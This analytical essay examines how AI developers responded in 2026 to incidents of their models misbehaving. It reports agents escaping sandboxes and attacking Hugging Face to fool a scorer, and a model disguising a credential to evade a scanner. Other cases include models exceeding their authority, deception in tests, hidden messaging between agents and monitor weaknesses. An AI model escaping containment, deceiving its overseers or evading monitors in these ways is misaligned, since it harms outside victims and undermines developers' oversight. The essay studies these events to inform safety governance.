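In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Other developers soon disclosed similar attacks. These incidents weakened the claim that misbehaviour in staged tests has no bearing on real-world behaviour. However, Understanding AI notes that many of the models were running without their usual restrictions on hacking.

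The critics had a stronger case about motives. The best-known staged tests had shown models trying to avoid modification, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to do well on an evaluation. Even that motive took weeks to establish properly. At first, outsiders thought the agents wanted to steal the answers. According to Platformer, investigators from METR and Redwood found that the agents already knew how to work out the answers, and that most of those involved in the attack wanted to learn how to fool the automated scorer. If investigators who can read the agents' written reasoning can revise their account of what happened, a board should be wary of anyone who is sure of a model's intentions after one staged test.

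Greenblatt's prediction held up well. Behaviour that anyone could understand, with a real victim, got far more attention than any probe had. The agents' written reasoning then helped people interpret it, as he had expected. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes an excerpt in which one agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" before the group continued, which makes an innocent misunderstanding less likely.

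He was also right that solid behavioural evidence might not be enough. When Platformer's author posted about the agents on Bluesky, people replied that the attack was a marketing stunt, that software has no intentions, or that the models were copying science fiction. The first is very hard to believe, since the incident involved the police. The other two have little bearing on the danger, since a company under attack is no safer if the attacker has no intentions. Replies on Bluesky are poor evidence of what directors think, but a board could hear more careful versions of these objections. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* lists several, including that the test invited hacking and that OpenAI may have built the test environment badly. It still concludes that this was misalignment, because a misaligned AI was always likely to pursue its assigned goal by means that nobody wanted.

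The evidence on habituation is mixed. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* observes that little about the hack was new. Yet two members of Congress cited it when they introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, according to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*. It probably drew a stronger reaction than earlier incidents because it harmed another company. Inside OpenAI, however, there are signs of the habituation that Yudkowsky and Soares feared. An employee told *Time* that related incidents had "been happening for a while", as the think tank CNAS (2026) notes. Outsiders may never hear about incidents that a company contains, so they can still be shocked by something its staff have come to expect.

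### From a bad act to a dangerous programme

OpenAI accepted more than many sceptics expected. According to its report *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first understood the attack mainly as a security problem, and later as the result of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. It called the incident a "warning shot" and quarantined the model mainly responsible. In that limited sense, OpenAI did what Redwood's shutdown plan asked, and Shlegeris's doubt was too pessimistic.

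But a director can accept all of this and still think the programme is safe enough to continue. OpenAI also blamed missing safeguards. In a test it designed afterwards, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when researchers gave it the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. A director who applied that factor to the whole programme would lower a 25% estimated chance of disaster to 0.25% and vote to continue. But the figure comes from one kind of evaluation and does not show how a more capable model, or one that had learned to hide such behaviour, would act.

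Others thought the same events were much more serious. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. Researchers told Axios that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). OpenAI agreed that it needed to improve its models' alignment as well as its security, so much of the remaining disagreement is about whether its fixes will work. METR wants independent investigators to determine whether a developer's planned measures address the cause of a failure, and says this could take weeks or months (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). A board that has to decide sooner will rely largely on what the model's developers tell it.

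Evidence about what a model can do may be easier to act on, because people don't have to agree about its intentions. In July Platformer pointed out that the attack seemed to meet OpenAI's definition of a "Critical" ability in cybersecurity, the level at which its framework called for a halt. When Platformer asked whether the model qualified, OpenAI did not respond.

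## What have AI developers done with alarming findings?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both described evidence that their models misbehaved and what they stopped as a result. These cases are closer to the decision in *AI 2027* than any case from aviation or medicine. But the companies chose what to disclose, and they may not have published findings that changed nothing.

In one early case, a warning did not lead to a real halt. In spring 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 saved during development. This version schemed and deceived so often in staged tests that Apollo advised against releasing it, even for use inside Anthropic. Anthropic published this advice in its report on the model's safety tests. It blamed much of the behaviour on a tendency to follow harmful instructions too readily, said it had largely fixed this, and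 released the finished model in May.

Anthropic followed the advice literally by never releasing the snapshot, which was easy because it had always meant to train the model further. Deciding whether the repaired model was safe was harder, and Anthropic did so without asking Apollo to formally assess the final version. Its diagnosis may well have been right, but Anthropic diagnosed the fault, repaired it and approved the repair while also wanting to release the model.

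### The model OpenAI took away from its staff

In 2026 OpenAI gave some employees monitored access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. Earlier models had usually given up when they met a security barrier, but this one often looked for a way around it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives two examples. In one, staff told the model to report its results only on the company's internal chat, though entrants to the public benchmark it was working on were asked to post theirs online. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its isolated environment, then posted its results online. In the other, the model disguised a credential to get past a security scanner and stated that purpose in its written reasoning.

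OpenAI quickly closed the public post, but other entrants had already read it, and several later records drew on the method. The post revealed only a better way to train a small language model, but if it had revealed something dangerous, pausing the model would not have undone the disclosure.

The company paused access to the model. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews a whole session instead of single actions and can interrupt it. It then replayed a small number of situations where the model had misbehaved and found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. It judged all the missed actions to be low severity and restored limited access.

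This was a fairly easy test, because a safeguard designed after a set of failures should do well on those same failures. OpenAI also gave no figures. One of the missed actions was a command to stop every process on the machine that the model had permission to stop. It did no harm only because it timed out, though the damage might have been small anyway. Dillon and Tinsley's volunteers rated a manager who avoided failure by luck about as highly as one who succeeded, and a company that grades its model's actions partly by their outcomes could make the same mistake.

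When the monitor interrupts a session, the employee using the model, who presumably wants the work finished, decides whether it was a false alarm and can let the work continue. Mulloy had a similar power at NASA, where he imposed the launch constraint on the shuttle's boosters and waived it six times. OpenAI says it has been adjusting the safeguards to interrupt people less often. That is sensible if most alarms are false, but someone should check what the monitor no longer catches.

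### Hugging Face and the August pause

OpenAI published that account on 20 July and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since access had resumed. On the same day, it concluded that its own agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, about a week before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI traced the attack mainly to a research model from a group it began training over May and June. OpenAI had not enabled internet access or communication between agents in many of these experiments, but a shared message board emerged anyway. The company did not understand where this could lead until July, after another company had suffered the consequences. Even if OpenAI's executives had been willing to stop,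 they could not have acted on a danger that nobody had yet explained to them.

Once OpenAI understood the problem, it quickly stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company later provided a more restricted way to run code and reviewed each workload before letting it resume.

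On 18 August OpenAI announced a further halt. For two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results, on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the breach and to early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued, although its headline suggests a complete stop.

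The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI had said it first wanted to study the models' behaviour in smaller runs, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. These conditions are reasonable, but without a threshold for any of them, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met them or just decided it had waited long enough.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI presented the measures as part of a broader tightening of standards, not just a response to one accident. When explaining a pause, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, also pointed to rivals, citing an urgent need "to prepare for the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI".

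### A rule that puts the burden on continuing

One of OpenAI's changes in August was a small stopping rule. The company now aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors raising a concern. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, the responsible teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false positive. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

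Under this rule, OpenAI's staff have to show that an alarm is mistaken before they can carry on, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to prove that *Challenger* was unsafe. Nobody has to persuade a board, and the halt covers only the activity that set off the alarm, so stopping is easy and causes little disruption. But staff who face frequent false alarms and a short deadline may get into the habit of dismissing alarms. A weekly count of how many alerts staff dismissed, and how many of those turned out to be real, would show whether this was happening.

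OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20% to the computing power used by the models it monitors, according to Help Net Security. With a fixed computing budget, OpenAI would do about 17% less of the monitored work, equivalent to losing two months a year. The pauses in August and September totalled 25 days, so OpenAI seems to have given up more of this work to monitoring than to pausing. One likely reason is that development can continue during monitoring, while a pause visibly delays the next model.

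OpenAI also wrote that its new standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Some work on Astra remained paused until the company could move it to more secure systems, starting with safety research. Even so, OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level, and began releasing it two days later with its most advanced hacking abilities restricted. The finding therefore led to stronger safeguards and a short delay, as less than four weeks had passed since the company first said it could not rule out that level.

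### Eleven days in September

By September OpenAI was training its most advanced models in what it called an offline world, a stored copy of part of the web where they could practise browsing without accessing real sites. On 20 September a model got out of this environment by exploiting a configuration error. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the model reached an outside chatbot.

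Accounts of the pause that followed differ slightly. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes a statement from OpenAI that it paused after the incident on 20 September and resumed on 1 October, which gives the usual figure of 11 days. But OpenAI announced the wider pause only in late September, and said then what it would stop, so some of the work may have been paused for less time.

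During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents look for ways to escape. They found previously unknown software flaws, ways out of the virtual machines meant to contain them, and a hidden method of passing messages between agents. They also found weaknesses in almost every service that still connected the research systems to the outside. The pause was worthwhile because OpenAI would have missed all of these problems if it had corrected only the original error and carried on.

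It is harder to say whether the repairs were enough. The Tribune quotes OpenAI as saying that its agents had found no way to get online that they could "trivially exploit" without its monitors noticing. That doesn't rule out routes that take some effort. OpenAI also relied on its most capable hacking models to find the holes, and a misaligned model might not report every hole it found. There is no evidence that this happened, but in the *AI 2027* scenario, Agent-4 holds back on alignment research in much the same way.

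On 22 October METR and Redwood Research published the results of a pilot review they had done earlier in the year. They had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood said they had not verified the fixes.

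By then OpenAI had been training again for three weeks. Patches to known flaws are usually easy to test, so the reviewers could probably have checked them fairly quickly if the company had made this a condition of restarting. The condition would also have been modest, because the reviewers would have had to check only whether particular flaws were fixed, not whether any model was aligned.

OpenAI still trains these models without live internet access. It plans to restore access once its safeguards have improved enough, but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that the company did not describe those improvements. This restriction may last much longer than the pause did, because training can continue under it.

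### The release that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September, during the pause, news came that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI researchers had raised safety concerns, and in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

This is the clearest case of a developer holding back a finished product because of an alignment finding. The other cases at OpenAI mostly involved a security breach and ended once the company had repaired it. Here the fault was in the model's own behaviour, and there was no configuration error to correct. The hold has also lasted longer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, 51 days after the news, still cited the model as one the company was holding back while it worked to meet its safety standards.

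In the meantime, OpenAI could sell an older model, GPT-6 Astra. It had been on the market for less than a month, so customers had little reason to leave. NASA also had an alternative in 2024, when it could bring Starliner's crew home on another spacecraft. A company whose only competitive model had failed the same tests would have had much more to lose.

It is unclear who made the decision. According to the November post, staff "may" review such judgements with an internal Safety Advisory Group, and the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee oversees them. That committee can block a release. If it blocked GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI could say so and give outsiders their first evidence that this check works in practice. If executives decided alone, the case shows only that they were willing to stop this time.

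### Anthropic's summer pauses

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations. It found the attacks by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs. The victims were real organisations, so a director who heard only the rate might have underestimated how serious the attacks were.

Anthropic then paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). It also halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside companies. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing some new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each team had to meet set security criteria before its members could return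 to their usual jobs.

That was a good exit condition because engineers who wanted to return to building products could do so by finishing the safeguards. Biologists in 1974 could similarly shorten their moratorium by breeding safer bacteria. Axios nevertheless observed that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was "stopping", and that both preferred the term "pacing".

In the spring, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, citing the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. Some people doubted this explanation. Adepu reports in *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* that OpenAI told investors Anthropic simply lacked the computing power to offer the model widely. A participant in the discussion of *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* instead called the decision "a very strong signal" because Anthropic might have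 sacrificed revenue and market share.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in its own account, but both accounts could be partly true. If Anthropic could not have served many customers anyway, it gave up less by restricting the model to a few, so the decision is weaker evidence of what it would do if a halt were expensive.

### A delay without an incident

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data, by six weeks, from November to January. Some headlines described this as a delay to release, but the postponement applies to pretraining, although a later start presumably means a later release. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had separately paused general releases of new advanced models, and that Amodei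 described the delays in launching models, internally and commercially, as "costly". The pause on releases was evidently incomplete, since the same report notes that Anthropic had continued to update its Mythos and Fable models in recent months.

Amodei said no safety or security incident prompted the decision. The company would use the time to protect the model's weights against theft and to improve alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders of the teams that build its models. Amodei said he might extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

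Anthropic was under pressure when it announced this halt, so it may not have acted purely as a precaution. Several safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. On 19 November, the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters called for a ban on using AI to build more capable AI, and a coalition had just declared that it was not a safe laboratory. The weekend before the announcement, rumours were spreading that it had found a way to defeat encryption, though Anthropic had not confirmed them and some experts thought them overblown. If the halt was purely precautionary, it is more impressive than the others, because executives usually find it easier to stop after something has gone wrong.

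The delay was a real concession. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at six to 12 months, at most. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that, and a larger part of any lead over an American rival. But METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. Even if Anthropic lost six weeks of a year's work, it would still make nearly 1.8 times as much progress as in the previous year. It would lose less than that, because other research continues while pretraining is delayed.

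The company's shares rose about 7% at the opening and closed 15.9% higher. Scripps News gives a market value of about $1.3 trillion, which implies a gain of roughly $200 billion in a day. The reason for the rise is uncertain. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks and had already fallen far below their first-day peak, so large movements were normal, and the encryption rumours may have attracted some buyers. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it counts against any chief executive's claim that the market would never tolerate a safety delay.

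### Fourteen days before a model helps build the next

Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on future models, a much shorter version of the wait that Amodei wants the law to require. How much Anthropic learns in that time will depend on what it does with the model. OpenAI's existing tests missed the faults in its long-running model, which it found only when employees used the model for real work. A model could pass two weeks of similar tests and still misbehave afterwards. Anthropic would learn more by giving the model a limited amount of ordinary work under close monitoring, well away from the training of future models.

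Outside evaluators could help to judge the results, and Anthropic has begun to let some work inside the company, with a promise of access like an employee's. thezvi thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has fully kept this promise, because both have intellectual property to protect and find complete openness expensive and annoying. The concern about trade secrets is legitimate, but an evaluator who can't see how a model was trained will find it harder to tell whether the company has removed a fault or hidden it.

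### The record so far

The table summarises the main cases. "Unclear" means that the public accounts described above do not settle the point.

| Case | Finding | Who decided | What stopped | What continued | Length | Exit condition | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 snapshot, 2025 | Frequent deception in tests | Anthropic | Release of that snapshot | Development, then release of the finished model | No separate halt | Company satisfied with its repair | Apollo tested the snapshot, but did not formally assess the final model |
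| Long-running model, 2026 | Getting round security barriers | OpenAI | Staff access | Work on safeguards | Unclear | Company's own replay test | None mentioned |
| Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | Attack on another company | OpenAI | Research use with code or internet tools | Work without them | Varied by workload | Case-by-case assessment | METR and Redwood investigated the attack |
| August pause, 2026 | The breach, and Astra's hacking ability | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for release models; largest run | Smaller runs and evaluations | Two weeks; largest run until 28 August | Safer systems, more evidence of alignment | Unclear |
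| September pause, 2026 | Model left its offline environment | OpenAI | Training of the most advanced models | Public products, security testing | About 11 days | Search for flaws, then repairs | METR and Redwood had not verified fixes to flaws they found earlier |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Exceeding its authority in tests | OpenAI | Public release | Sale of GPT-6 Astra | At least 51 days | Meeting company standards | Unclear |
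| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Attacks on three organisations | Anthropic | Some training, outside cyber evaluations, some product work | Other training and releases | Several weeks | Security criteria for reassigned teams | Unclear |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | No incident | Anthropic | Pretraining of the next model; some releases | Existing products, other research | At least six weeks | Company satisfied in January | Evaluators inside the company, with limited access |

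### Google, Meta and xAI

Other developers have given much less detail. On 18 September Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May during a cybersecurity test. KTVU reports that Google disclosed this only after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*. If Google stopped any work between May and September, it did so without announcing it.

Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse model had attacked another company after an outside evaluator's test accidentally gave it internet access. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, but suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down. Meta's Llama 4 model had also come out slightly late, in April 2025, after the company hit some "snags", according to Palazzolo in *AI Agenda*, which doesn't indicate that they concerned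 safety. Developers often postpone models because they perform badly or because computing power is short, and a count of safety halts should exclude such delays.

xAI does not appear to have announced a halt for safety. It released Grok 4.6 in August, while OpenAI's largest run was on hold. Elon Musk, who runs the company, publicly endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace the next month, but that is some way from slowing down.

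Anthropic and Meta made their own disclosures within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, and Google did so in September. It is hard to know whether OpenAI's admission prompted theirs, but a company that hears how a rival's test went wrong has good reason to recheck its own. For that reason, OpenAI's disclosure may have done more for safety than its pauses, which stopped work at only one company.

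### What governments did

American officials responded mainly with investigations. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach in September, and by the end of the month the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, Reuters reported. An investigation does not stop a training run, but it may make executives more careful about continuing after a warning that a regulator could later read.

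President Trump said in late September that the United States would not slow the industry, and days later he signed the voluntary accord under which companies monitor themselves. His administration did agree with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a step that Amodei applauded. The hotline could help each government understand an accident in the other's country before assuming the worst, but it doesn't give either one a way to halt AI development.

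The president refused to slow AI development, which left these decisions mostly to the companies. Their executives could expect little blame from the White House for carrying on, and a company that paused had no assurance that its American competitors would have to do the same.

### Did they stop, or pause for repairs?

An optimist can say that the sceptics were wrong. Shlegeris doubted that catching a model trying to escape would persuade a developer even to slow down. In 2026 OpenAI withdrew a model from its own staff, paused its most important training twice, and shelved a finished product. Anthropic stopped some of its training and later postponed its next model, though no incident had forced it to. The companies were competing fiercely, and no law required most of these steps.

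A sceptic can accept all of those facts and still point out that the halts were short. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, or about 7% of a year, while the shortest completed moratorium on biological research lasted seven months. The developers also chose what to stop and for how long, and judged whether they had done enough to resume. In September, OpenAI found holes in its defences, repaired them and resumed work on much the same models.

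The sceptic's description fits the training pauses better, but a short halt is not necessarily a bad one. If a model escapes through a configuration error, and the developer fixes the error and searches hard for others, keeping the programme idle for six more months may achieve little. The length of a halt should depend on how long the problem takes to solve.

The developers solved a narrower problem than the one the incidents revealed. OpenAI's repairs made it harder for a model to escape, but did not show that the model would no longer try. OpenAI acknowledges in its November post that it relies heavily on security and isolation during research because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. It also trained its models to behave better and required more evidence that they would. But ending a halt once containment is stronger leaves the company dependent on that containment,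 and each new model is better at finding weaknesses in it.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the important exception. OpenAI could not fix the model's behaviour by patching a security flaw, and it held the model back for at least seven weeks rather than releasing it with a few more restrictions. This suggests that an alignment finding can delay a release for longer than a security failure stops training. It doesn't show that OpenAI would cancel a model or stop developing its successors for the same reason.

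The public record probably makes developers look readier to stop than they are, because they have much more reason to announce a pause than to announce that they ignored a warning. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Many of these cases may have been trivial, and one pause could respond to dozens of them, but there were clearly far more incidents than pauses. To work out how often OpenAI's executives stopped after a serious alert, outsiders would need to know how many such alerts reached them.

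Anthropic will face a more revealing choice in January. When it announced its delay, it could count on restarting within weeks. If its security or alignment work is behind schedule in January, it will have to extend the delay with no known end date, while its competitors release new models and its shareholders wait for the next one.
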